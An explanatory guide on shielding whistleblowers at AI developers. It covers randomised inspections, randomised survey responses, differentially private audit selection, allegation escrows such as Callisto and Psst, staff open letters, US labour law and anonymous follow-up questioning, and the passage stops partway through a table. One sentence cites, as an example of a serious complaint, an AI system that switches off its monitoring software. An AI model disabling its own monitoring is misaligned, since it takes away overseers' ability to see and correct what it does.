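Delay and minimum counts suit problems that many people see and that last for months. Examples include testers regularly skipping a second run to meet a deadline, managers discouraging bad news, and safety reports repeatedly omitting awkward results. A regulator loses little by waiting for several accounts of such a problem, and may need them to show a pattern. Each reporter is also harder to identify, because many people could have given the same account.

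A report of a specific danger can't wait if people could be hurt before the next report arrives, or if the company might delete the evidence. Delay may also protect nobody when very few people know the fact, because more reports may never come. Only six people know about the engineer's missing monitoring test, and it is urgent because her company is about to release its model. If she has also noticed that the company often leaves out bad results, she could save that for a staff survey or a later report, as long as she doesn't mention the monitoring test again.

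## Can an authority act on a report without revealing that there was one?

If a regulator acts on the engineer's letter, the company will usually notice. The International Labour Organization's Labour Inspection Convention of 1947 forbids inspectors to tell an employer that a complaint prompted their visit. But if inspectors rarely visit, and then arrive two weeks after the engineer asked a question at the weekly meeting, the project lead can infer that someone complained.

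The engineer needs plausible deniability, which means that whatever the company sees could well have happened without a report from her. A regulator can give her this only if it sometimes takes the same action when nobody has reported anything.

### How much an inspection reveals

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody has reported it in a given quarter. A report always leads to an inspection, and in quarters without a report there is a 5 percent chance of a routine inspection. In 1,000 such quarters, 100 inspections would follow reports and 45 would be routine. An inspection would therefore raise the company's estimate of the chance that somebody had reported it from 10 percent to 69 percent (100/145). If the chance of a routine inspection were 50 percent, there would be 450 routine inspections, and the estimate would rise to only 18 percent (100/550).

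The company also has to work out which of the six people reported. In the earlier example, if the company knew that one of them had written to the regulator, it would be 69 percent sure it was the engineer (the match with the other 69 percent is a coincidence). Multiplying the two figures gives the probability, from the company's point of view, that she reported.

| Chance of a routine inspection | Belief that somebody reported | Belief that the engineer did |
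|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 48% |
| 20% | 36% | 25% |
| 50% | 18% | 13% |
| 90% | 11% | 8% |

These figures assume that inspectors behave the same way with or without a report. If they ask only for the monitoring test, the relevant routine chance is the chance that they would have asked for that test without a report, which may be close to zero.

### How a manager can use inspections to enforce silence

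*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a game between an authority, a manager who may be misbehaving and an employee who could report him. The manager threatens to retaliate against the employee if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after reports, the employee can avoid retaliation by keeping quiet, and the manager never has to carry out his threat. An authority that responds too readily to reports may therefore stop receiving them.

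Suppose the manager punishes the employee after every inspection, whatever prompted it. If every report leads to an inspection and the chance of an inspection without a report is 5 percent, reporting raises her risk of punishment by 95 percentage points. If that chance is 50 percent, reporting raises her risk by only 50 points, because she already faces a 50 percent risk if she stays silent. The threat is also more burdensome for the manager to carry out, since he has to punish people who said nothing.

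The authority can shrink this gap further by ignoring some reports. If it inspected after 60 percent of reports and in 50 percent of quarters without one, reporting would add only 10 percentage points to both the employee's risk and the chance of an inspection, which is what the report was meant to bring about.

### Randomised answers

Survey researchers had already used chance to protect people who reveal something sensitive. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed giving each interviewee a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. Suppose an AI developer wants to know how many of its staff have seen a manager withhold a test result. The spinner points to "have seen it" with a probability of, say, 75 percent, and otherwise to "have not seen it". Each employee says only whether the spinner points to her group, so a yes could come from someone in either group.

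The interviewer can still estimate the total. If a share s of the staff have seen a result withheld, the expected share of yes answers, y, is:

y = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives s = (y + p − 1) / (2p − 1). If 40 percent of staff say yes, the estimate is 0.15/0.5, or 30 percent.

The protection makes the survey less precise. Warner calculated that with p at 75 percent and a population split evenly between the two groups, the survey would need about 400 people to be as precise as one with 100 honest direct answers. If all six people on the engineer's project used the spinner, the estimate would typically be wrong by about two people.

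The method also works only if people follow the spinner. A frightened employee can say no wherever it points, and if many do, a yes becomes incriminating again.

### The experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, avoided this problem by using software to randomise. They worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that wanted to learn how managers treated its workers. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from 112 production teams at two of its factories, outside working hours, and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

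Roughly half the workers, chosen at random, answered in the ordinary way. For the rest, the software kept every yes but changed one in five noes to a yes. The interviewers explained this beforehand, so workers knew that a recorded yes would not prove they had complained. The analysis covers 2,143 workers, fewer than were interviewed, mainly because the researchers discarded the surveys of one interviewer who had not followed the recording procedure.

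| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with randomised recording | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The increases exclude the complaints that the software added. If the software records complaints from a share y of the workers, the share who meant to complain is (y − 0.2) / 0.8. Across all the groups with randomised recording, 7.7 percent reported sexual harassment, so the software would have recorded complaints from about 26 percent. A supervisor who saw one worker's recorded complaint would have known only that there was a 29 percent chance the worker had made it.

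Boudreau and colleagues also tried making friendly conversation before the sensitive questions and not asking which team a worker belonged to. Neither clearly increased reporting.

The extra reports seem to have come from the protection itself rather than from workers finding the explanation of the method reassuring. When interviewers later asked everyone directly about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, the two groups gave similar answers. Confusion does not explain the extra reports either. About 9 percent of the workers with randomised recording got at least one question about the method wrong, but even if all of them had meant to answer no, reports of each type would still have risen by more than 3.5 points.

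Nobody checked whether the extra reports were true. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers did not invent complaints, which is plausible given the stigma in Bangladesh but might not hold everywhere. Workers also had to trust the interviewer, who heard their real answers.

A company cannot fairly discipline a supervisor over a complaint that software may have created, but it can still learn how common the problem is and whether a few managers are responsible. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 40 percent of the teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8 percent of those teams had a second. A rule requiring at least two reports per team would have missed most of the problem.

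#### Why it would not work for the engineer

Suppose the regulator used the same software to ask all six people on the project whether the safety report omitted a dangerous result. Even if all six said no, the software would have a 74 percent chance of recording at least one yes. If the regulator had initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that exactly one person would say yes and a 90 percent chance that nobody would, seeing at least one recorded yes would raise the 10 percent to only 13 percent.

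Software can also change a "no" answer to "yes", but it cannot invent a detail such as a missing monitoring test. The engineer's letter contains a fact that would hardly ever appear by chance, so randomising her answer would not hide it. The regulator would have to randomise its own actions instead.

### A guarantee for each report

Richter and Kusner study how an auditor could act on a report without revealing that there was one. Their auditor receives reports about several targets, such as companies, teams or product lines, and inspects one target each round. The inspection settles all waiting reports about that target, so its report count returns to zero. In an AI setting, the auditor could be a regulator, a government safety institute or an independent evaluator.

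The employer in this model knows the auditor's method, sees every inspection and may know about every other report, but it doesn't know whether one particular report exists.

Richter and Kusner measure the reporter's protection with differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much one person's data can affect what others see. They compare two histories that are identical except that the engineer sent her report in only one of them. For any set A of possible inspection sequences, they require:

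Pr(A with her report) ≤ Pr(A without her report) + δ

The same must hold with the two histories swapped. This rule is called (0, δ)-differential privacy. The zero means the rule allows no difference beyond δ, such as a percentage increase.

With δ = 0.1, one report can change the chance of any outcome by at most 10 percentage points. If the company's method for inferring a report from the inspections gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was no report, it can detect a real one at most 20 percent of the time. A company that thinks a report is as likely as not would be right half the time by guessing, and at most 55 percent of the time after studying the inspections.

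The guarantee limits how often the company guesses right overall, but a rare outcome could still expose the engineer. Suppose a regulator never inspected her company without a report and inspected it after one report in ten. The gap between the two inspection rates would be 0.1, which satisfies the rule, but any inspection would prove that somebody had reported. The methods that Richter and Kusner examine avoid this because every target always has some chance of inspection.

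### Why randomised response hardly reacts

Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious method, applying Warner's idea to the choice of target, can never do much better than ignoring the reports. In each round of this method, the auditor picks either a random target or the one with the most reports.

Suppose there are ten targets and no reports. Each target has a 10 percent chance of an inspection. If one report arrives about the engineer's company, that company becomes the most reported target, and with δ = 0.1 its chance may rise to 20 percent at most. To stay within that limit, the auditor has to choose at random at least 89 percent of the time. For C targets, the minimum share of random choices is 1 − δC/(C − 1).

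This auditor considers only which company has the most reports, so a company with 1,000 reports also has at most a 20 percent chance of being audited. The auditor therefore misses the most-reported company at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if it ignored the reports. These are the most favourable figures, but the setting that Richter and Kusner prove safe for any number of rounds is 99 percent random.

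### Noisy running counts

An authority could add random noise to the number of reports about each target, then inspect the target with the highest noisy count. A single report will rarely change which target is inspected, but a target with many more reports than the others will usually still be chosen.

A report stays in the count until the next inspection, so the noise has to hide its effect on a series of totals. Richter and Kusner use a known technique that reuses earlier random numbers. Each total includes the newest random number in full, half of the one before it, three-eighths of the one before that, and so on. After an inspection, the auditor restarts that target's count with fresh noise.

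With δ = 0.1, the noise in a count after 100 rounds is typically about ten reports. Planning for 1,000 rounds raises this only to about 13, but halving δ doubles the noise. The table applies these noise levels to ten targets that have gone 100 rounds without an inspection. One has some reports and the other nine have none.

| Reports about the leading target | Randomised response misses it | Noisy counts miss it |
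|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 80% of the time | 88% of the time |
| 8 | At least 80% | 72% |
| 16 | At least 80% | 46% |
| 32 | At least 80% | 7% |

Richter and Kusner also simulated 1,000 rounds with 50 targets, one of which attracted five times as many reports as each of the others. The auditor with noisy counts did nearly as well as one that simply followed the reports, but randomised response left far more reports waiting.

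### What one report can achieve

Noisy counts help when dozens of people complain about the same company, but the engineer may be the only person who reports the missing test. No other method could solve this, because δ limits both how much her report exposes her and how much it can accomplish. If her company had a 10 percent chance of being inspected without her letter, the letter could raise that to 20 percent at most. For her letter to lead to an inspection 90 percent of the time, the regulator would have to inspect the company 80 percent of the time without it.

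If five colleagues each send a report, together they can change the chance of an inspection by up to 50 percentage points, and each report keeps its own protection. If the engineer sends all five, however, the company's ability to detect her involvement also grows fivefold. The auditor can allow for this by choosing a smaller δ, but must then add more noise.

The model's auditor also aims to inspect the target with the most reports, which may not be the most dangerous one. Forty complaints about sloppy paperwork would outrank a single complaint about an AI system that switches off its monitoring software. Counting a serious report as ten ordinary ones would not help, because the auditor would then need ten times as much noise to hide it.

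Richter and Kusner acknowledge other limits. They assume that the auditor keeps the reports secret, and they tested the method only in simulations because they had no data from real audits. Their guarantee also covers only what the employer learns from the choice of targets. A reporter could still be identified through access logs, an audit with too narrow a scope, or a manager who remembers what the reporter said at a meeting.

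### Using routine inspections as cover

A regulator can respond fully to a single report if the company cannot see the response. It could inspect every AI developer each quarter and always ask for the same material, such as all tests for dangerous behaviour and all drafts of the safety report. Because every developer would receive the same request, a company could not infer from it whether anyone had reported a concern. But inspectors who had read the engineer's letter would know which results to compare with which draft.

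The risk returns when inspectors start asking questions. Suppose the company hands over 400 test runs and inspectors normally ask about 20 of them, chosen at random, so the monitoring test has a 5 percent chance of being included. If the company thought it 10 percent likely that somebody had reported the test, a question about it would raise that estimate to 69 percent, just as a rare inspection did in the first example.

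Asking about a whole category would be safer. If inspectors ask every developer to explain every run that it rejected as faulty, they will ask about the monitoring test whether or not the engineer had written to them. They should ask this routinely, because a company may wonder why inspectors are suddenly interested in rejected runs.

Such inspections are expensive. A regulator overseeing ten developers would carry out 40 inspections a year, compared with about two if each developer had a 5 percent chance of being inspected each quarter. Companies would also spend time answering questions about tests that nobody had complained about. But inspectors might find the missing test themselves, in which case the engineer would not have to report it.

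Fixed inspection dates hide reports well but give a company time to tidy its files. The regulator could instead choose the dates at random at the start of the year and keep them secret. The company could not predict them, and they would still be unrelated to any report that arrived later.

A quarterly inspection may also come too late for the engineer's warning to matter. If the regulator inspected before every major release, it could look for the missing test in time without giving the company a reason to suspect a report. Otherwise, it would have to wait for the next routine visit or arrive early. If the danger justified an early visit, the regulator could at least warn the engineer first, so she could get legal advice before the inspectors arrived.

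## Is it safer to report together than alone?

A joint report gives the reporters less anonymity but makes them harder to discredit or fire. If the engineer and four of her colleagues all sign the letter to the regulator, the company can easily work out who wrote it. But it can't blame the report on one difficult employee, and it would lose most of the project's staff if it dismissed all five. The regulator also gets five accounts to compare.

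AI developers have a particular reason to avoid such losses. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that top researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them enormous leverage over their employers. An engineer who runs tests probably has less leverage.

Reporting in a group of two or three is a worse trade-off than reporting in a group of five. Suppose the company learns how many of the six reported, but not which ones. The table uses the weights from the earlier example and assumes that the likelihood of any group is proportional to the product of its members' weights.

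| Number who reported | Suspicion of the engineer | Suspicion of the analyst | Suspicion of each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 17% | 3% |
| 2 | 87% | 58% | 14% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% | 54% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The engineer is already the main suspect, so she loses little anonymity when others report with her. Her four quiet colleagues lose a lot, even if they don't join. She therefore needs help from the people whose anonymity it would reduce most. The regulator can reduce this risk by never telling the company how many people reported.

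### Who goes first?

Many people would support a complaint but won't start one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) compares them to hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe, none of which will dive first in case a killer whale is waiting. The paper gives two reasons for this first-mover problem. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish, and she may doubt that what she saw was wrong until somebody else objects. The engineer might have this doubt, since the project lead told her the run was faulty.

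Mark MacGann, who leaked more than 100,000 Uber records, waited many months for other worried colleagues to come forward, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. The engineer's colleagues may therefore share her worry without showing it.

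She could ask her five colleagues to report with her, but anyone she asks could tell the project lead. If each had a 10 percent chance of doing so, asking all five would carry a 41 percent risk of exposure before she had reported anything. Asking only the analyst, who has already complained, would reduce that risk to 10 percent. Even a loyal colleague might later have to choose between lying to an investigator and naming her.

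It would be safer for her to start by asking the analyst about the work, such as whether he thinks the run was valid. From his answer, she would learn whether he might join her, without having to mention the regulator.

### How an escrow works

Ayres and Unkovic proposed a way for people to find each other without asking around. Their main example is sexual harassment at a university, where an independent agent would run an escrow in four steps:

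1. A student deposits a complaint about a professor and asks the agent to release it only if, say, one other person complains about him.
2. The agent keeps the complaint sealed and tells nobody that it exists.
3. When another complaint about the professor arrives, the agent checks that the two are similar enough to count as a match.
4. The agent sends both to the university at the same time.

Neither student knows whether she is the first to report, so neither has to come forward alone. The third step is difficult because the reports may describe different kinds of conduct. If one student reports a threat to lower her grades and another reports crude jokes in lectures, releasing both reports would leave the first student almost as alone as before.

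An escrow can also reduce the number of complaints that reach anyone. A student who would have complained openly might instead make a deposit that stays sealed forever. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors pursue their complaints alone at any time. They expect escrows to help most where people report too little and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing. They also suggest using escrows for whistleblowing, including some that release information to a newspaper only once the newspaper would have several sources.

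Project Callisto built an escrow that let students who had experienced sexual assault choose to have a report released only if somebody else named the same person. By 2018 it was running at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students, according to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018). Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report as those who didn't, and the average time before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. But those who visited the site may already have been more willing to report, and neither figure measures how often reports matched.

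Callisto relies on offenders having several victims. Ayres and Unkovic cite a study of 92 workplace harassers who averaged 2.3 targets each. Matches could still be rare, just as second reports from the same team were rare in the Bangladeshi garment factories.

### An escrow that nobody can open alone

An employer might bribe the escrow agent, pressure it or break into its computers. Arun and colleagues replace the single agent with several independent organisations and split each report among them.

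They use a technique called secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and there are three organisations. The reporter's computer picks a random line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each organisation one point on it. The first gets 10, the second 13 and the third 16. Any two organisations can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7, but one organisation can't find it alone because a single point fits every possible secret. The real system uses much larger numbers and requires a majority of the organisations to cooperate.

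Staff register in advance, ideally when they join the company, so that registering doesn't suggest that they have a complaint. Each receives a few single-use keys. When the engineer uses one, the organisations can tell that the report comes from a registered person, but not which one. They also file dummy reports at random times to hide the real ones.

Each reporter sets the minimum number of matching reports, including her own, that must be released together. If three matching reports have minimums of 2, 3 and 5, the system releases nothing, because no group of them meets every member's minimum. If a fourth arrives with a minimum of 3, the system releases it with the reports that have minimums of 2 and 3, but keeps the one with a minimum of 5 sealed. The authority then receives the real names of the reporters whose reports were released, so those reports are confidential rather than anonymous.

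An accused person could file a fake report against himself to see whether it matches a real one. Arun and colleagues deter this with a system that can't reveal a fake report without also revealing the faker's name. This would work less well on the engineer's project, because the project lead could ask a loyal tester to deposit a report about the missing test. The report would be true, and the tester could claim to be a sincere witness.

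Arun and colleagues also warn that one or two supporters may not help much against an employer. They suggest that a minimum of 50, or even 5,000, might be more appropriate, but the engineer's project could never reach either number.

### Psst and its digital safe

Since January 2025, the nonprofit Psst has run a "safe", an escrow for people in technology companies and government. According to TIME, Psst puts two people with similar concerns in touch only if both agree. On the Psst site, depositors can choose to wait for a match and then speak to a lawyer, speak to one immediately, or store a dated note that nobody else sees.

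GIJN reported that Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 deposits in a trial version of the safe. Psst had found at least one match, but its co-founder Jennifer Gibson could not give details. Most people wanted a lawyer right away. Few of the 55 deposits, which came from across the technology industry and government, were likely to concern the same company, let alone the same problem.

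In August 2025 Psst's staff still compared deposits themselves, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. A depositor therefore had to trust the staff with what she wrote. Trapp, an engineer who worked with Psst at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes prototypes that would remove this need by splitting each encrypted report between independent servers, which release the pieces only after a match.

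Trapp's team also built ways for a depositor to prove where she works without giving her name. One relies on LinkedIn, which may already have verified her work email address. Another gives her a random grocery list to send from her work account to her personal one. The mail server's digital signature then shows that she controls a company address. The email looks innocent, but an employer that knew about the method could search six mailboxes for grocery lists.

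The Applied Social Media Lab counts two reports as a match if they carry the same company name and the same issue label, such as "AI safety". Because that label is broad, the engineer's report might match one from a colleague who is worried about chatbots and teenagers. The two reports would then be released together, but each concern would still have only one witness.

### Would the engineer find a match?

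Suppose the analyst has a 40 percent chance of making a deposit about the missing test, and each of the other four has a 5 percent chance. If all of them would use the same escrow, the engineer has a 51 percent chance of a match. If only one in five of those willing to report has heard of it, her chance falls to 12 percent.

Ayres and Unkovic recognise this difficulty and advise starting with a small community in which everyone knows about the escrow. A single AI developer could be such a community. But staff might not trust an escrow chosen by the company, and might never hear of one run by an outside group.

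With the release so close, the engineer could set a deadline on her deposit, so that her lawyer sends the report alone if no match arrives within a week. The deadline would have little downside for her. Without one, the regulator might not learn of the danger until after the release, while she believed she had done something about it.

### Open letters from AI staff

Staff at AI developers have more often acted together through open letters. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (4 June 2024), 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism and not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks. Two later letters are *We Will Not Be Divided* (2026), which urged limits on military AI, and *Pacing the Frontier*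 (28 July 2026).

| Letter | Signers | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* | 13 | 6 |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | Over 450 in an early count | About half |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 on the first day | 267, or 24% |

The letters can solve part of the first-mover problem by showing people that others agree. *We Will Not Be Divided* argued that officials could play companies off against each other only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge".

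*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and OpenAI published a supportive statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing it therefore took less courage than signing *A Right to Warn*.

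#### Checking signatures without exposing the signers

An open letter with unnamed signers is worth little unless someone confirms that they are real employees. Engadget reported that every signer of *We Will Not Be Divided* was a verified current employee and that the original organisers did not work for Google or OpenAI. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) also described the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* as verified, but neither outlet explained how the signers were verified.

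Whoever checks signers' identities may end up with a list of their names. IPTF, a privacy group in the Ethereum community, observes that pressure to disclose identities falls on the people who verify them. In Venezuela in 2004, a legislator published the names of people who had signed a petition for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. Organisers of a staff letter can lower this risk by deleting proof of identity once they have checked it, or by using tools like Trapp's that never collect names.

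The published list can also help identify an anonymous signer. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, includes entries such as "Anonymous" followed by "Meta". Such an entry protects a signer well because she could be almost anyone at Meta, but "Anonymous, monitoring test project" would protect the engineer very little.

#### What happened to the signers

The seven people who signed *A Right to Warn* by name seem to have done fairly well. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. Nanda and Ziegler also signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name.

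But these careers are weak evidence about the risk to current staff, because Nanda was the only named signer who still worked for the company he was criticising. All four signers then at OpenAI withheld their names, and there is no public record of whether the company identified them.

Jacob Coxon, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, later resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. Curi reports that several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Sofia Liguori, who signed as a Google engineer, had left by November, when she spoke about the company's military contracts in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026). The signers also include a Jasmine Wang at OpenAI, and one of the three researchers the company dismissed in October has the same name. No public evidence connects that dismissal to the statement, which some of OpenAI's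 leaders had also signed.

#### An opinion is easier to share than a fact

Thousands of people can think AI development is moving too fast without seeing a restricted file, so a letter about policy can attract signers from across the industry. The engineer's letter depends on a test that only six people knew about. A thousand more signatures would add political weight, but they wouldn't add witnesses or widen the pool of suspects.

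A letter that avoids confidential facts is also easier to dismiss. Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that *A Right to Warn* and the accompanying interviews offered little detail. One of the letter's organisers made only one specific complaint in the New York Times, which was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signers said so little.

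### When US law protects joint action

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. Two people are enough, and one person can qualify if she is trying to start group action. If an employer fires employees for acting together, the National Labor Relations Board can order the employer to reinstate them and pay their lost wages. Employees have six months to file a charge.

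*Technical Support and Privacy*, a help page from the petition site Coworker.org, tells users they have a protected right to seek changes to their working conditions. It generally advises against anonymous petitions, but says many people who start one feel better about using their real names once enough colleagues have signed.

The Act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. The project lead would almost certainly be one. A senior engineer who assigns work to other testers might be one too, since her actual authority matters more than her job title. The Act also excludes independent contractors, whom AI developers may use for testing.

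The action must also concern the employees' own interests at work, which is a larger problem for the engineer. In Waters of Orchard Park (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board held that the Act did not protect the call because the nurses were worried about the patients' conditions rather than their own. A joint letter about a danger to the public could be unprotected for the same reason.

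Employees may generally discuss their pay and working conditions, but they can lose protection if they disclose trade secrets or other legitimately confidential business information. In NLRB v. Electrical Workers (1953), the Supreme Court also refused to protect television technicians who attacked the quality of their station's programmes in leaflets that didn't mention their labour dispute.

The six would have stronger legal protection if they asked management to let testers record disagreements in safety reports without punishment, because that request concerns their own work and doesn't disclose the test result. For the letter to the regulator, they would need to rely on whistleblower law instead.

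### Does a joint report spoil the evidence?

A company can portray a group of reporters as campaigners who agreed on a story. This criticism may have some merit, because people who discuss an event can start to remember it the same way. Ayres and Unkovic warn that hearing one accusation can lead others to reinterpret what they saw or to make false copycat claims.

Discussing the events before reporting is most dangerous when the case depends on memory. Suppose a mistaken witness has a 1 in 20 chance of remembering that the project lead ordered the deletion of the paragraph. Two mistaken witnesses who had never discussed it would both remember this 1 time in 400. If the second adopts the first's account, the chance is still 1 in 20, so the second account adds no evidence.

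Escrows reduce this problem because depositors don't know about each other's reports, unless they have secretly agreed to report. But the engineer and the analyst work together and have both raised the missing result, so an escrow can't keep them from knowing about each other's concerns. Before they discuss a joint report, each should write a dated account of what they personally saw and give it to a lawyer. They can then both sign a short letter and attach the two accounts, with any differences left in.

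The regulator should interview the two reporters separately and compare their accounts with the results file and the drafts. If the drafts show that the paragraph was removed, it doesn't matter whether the reporters discussed it with each other.

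## How can investigators question a reporter whose name they do not know?

Investigators can send questions to an inbox that the reporter opens with a code, or to an intermediary who knows her name. They often need to ask questions because a first report may be too vague to investigate, and they may have to close the case if she doesn't answer. But each answer also reveals something about her.

### How often anonymous reporters come back

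The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines to employers and so has an interest in making them look useful. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The table gives the figures for the median organisation. A report counts as substantiated if the investigation found it at least partly correct.

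| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that were anonymous | 54% | 55% |
| Anonymous reports whose sender returned at least once | 26% | 31% |
| Named reports substantiated | 50% | 50% |
| Anonymous reports substantiated | 34% | 34% |

Safecall, a competitor, gives a similar anonymous share, 56 percent, in *What the 2026 Benchmark Report tells us about speaking up* (2026). It also notes that investigations suffer when reports lack detail and the sender does not return.

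These medians give each organisation equal weight, but larger employers tend to receive a smaller share of their reports anonymously. NAVEX's breakdown by type of concern implies that only about 28 percent of all individual reports were anonymous. For product quality and safety, perhaps the closest category to the engineer's letter, the figure was 18 percent.

The return rate peaked at 36 percent in 2019. It includes anyone who logged in again, even if only to check on progress, so the share who answered a question may be lower. Some of those who did not return may have had no questions to answer.

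People tend to report different things anonymously than under their own names, so the gap between 50 and 34 percent does not prove that anonymity makes a report harder to confirm. Reports about imminent threats were anonymous 7 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for reports about incivility at work, which are harder to substantiate. Web reports were more often anonymous than phone reports, yet they were also more often substantiated.

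Some anonymous reports may fail because nobody looks into them properly. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research on audit committee members. The members found anonymous allegations less credible and often chose not to investigate them, especially when the allegations threatened the directors' reputations.

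NAVEX's substantiation rates also exclude cases closed for "insufficient information", which an answer from the reporter might have kept open. If 30 of 100 anonymous reports closed this way and investigators substantiated 34 percent of the other 70, they would have substantiated only about 24 of the original 100.

The best academic evidence on internal reporting also uses NAVEX's data. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, but well-run companies might also attract more reports and break fewer laws. Because this finding is about the number of reports, it does not show how much follow-up questions contribute.

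### Aviation: learn the name, then return it

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System lets analysts question a reporter by name before they erase it. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), guidance from the US aviation regulator, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the procedure:

1. A pilot sends a report with an identity strip, a section at the top containing her name and contact details.
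2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with her identity intact.
3. An analyst may phone her to clarify what happened.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it to her without keeping a copy.
5. Staff remove anything else that could identify her and destroy the original report.

NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes reporters' identities as "confidential, and ultimately, anonymous". NASA's reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, according to the agency's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA's guidance records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

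The returned strip is also a receipt. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person can prove that she reported the incident to NASA within ten days. A similar receipt could replace the dated form in a lawyer's files, and the engineer would then hold the only document linking her name to the letter.

But NASA has to ask all its questions before it returns the strip. This suits a system that collects lessons about safety. NASA (2021) states that the system is not a whistleblowing or enforcement system, and its former director, Connell, explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that it does not monitor or demand corrective action. A regulator investigating the engineer's company, though, might need to question her again months later, for example if the company claimed that a configuration error had invalidated the run. If the regulator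 had already erased her contact details, it couldn't ask her whether that was true.

### An inbox that stays open

Investigators can use a two-way inbox, like the one the European Commission provides for reports to the AI Office, to question a reporter without anyone learning her name. Encryption protects the messages, but investigators will get answers only if the reporter keeps her access code and logs in again.

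The investigator can reduce that dependence by putting the most important questions on the original form. For the engineer, these questions would be what type of test is missing, roughly when it took place and which records would confirm it. The inbox could then show her a date to return, and the investigator could post any new questions together so that she needs fewer visits.

The times of her replies can also identify her. Suppose she usually answers within a day but is silent for the two weeks when she is the only one of the six on holiday. A company that runs its own inbox could compare the gap with its leave calendar. She could avoid this by replying only on dates agreed in advance, chosen without regard to her own schedule, and by skipping some of them even when she is free.

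### What each answer reveals

Suppose the investigator asks how the engineer knows that the project lead approved the deletion, and she replies that she was at the meeting where he approved it. If three of the six people in the anonymity set attended, her answer halves the set. If all six were equally likely to be the reporter, it also removes one bit of uncertainty.

They are not equally suspect in the earlier example, where the engineer has 20 of the 29 points of suspicion. Suppose the other two people at the meeting were quiet colleagues with one point each. One harmless-looking sentence then rules out the analyst, the most plausible suspect after the engineer, and the engineer's share rises from 69 to 91 percent (20/22).

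A few yes-or-no answers can identify a reporter. If each answer divides the remaining possible reporters as evenly as possible, three answers are always enough to find one person among six, and eight are enough for 200.

The danger depends on who sees the answers. An investigator working for the company can compare them with the clearance list and the meeting invitations. A regulator may not have those records, but it could give the company the same clue by asking about the meeting or by including the answer in a case file the company later reads.

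Refusing to answer a question can reveal as much as answering it. If the investigator asks the reporter whether she attended each of three meetings, and she says no to two and refuses to answer about the third, the investigator can infer that she attended it. She and the investigator should therefore agree at the start on whole subjects that she will never discuss, such as her job, her location, which meetings she attended and what she has said to managers. She must then refuse those questions even when the true answer would be harmless.

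### How to investigate with less exposure

An investigator can often replace a question about the reporter with one about the evidence.

| Risky question | Safer question | What the safer question avoids |
|---|---|---|
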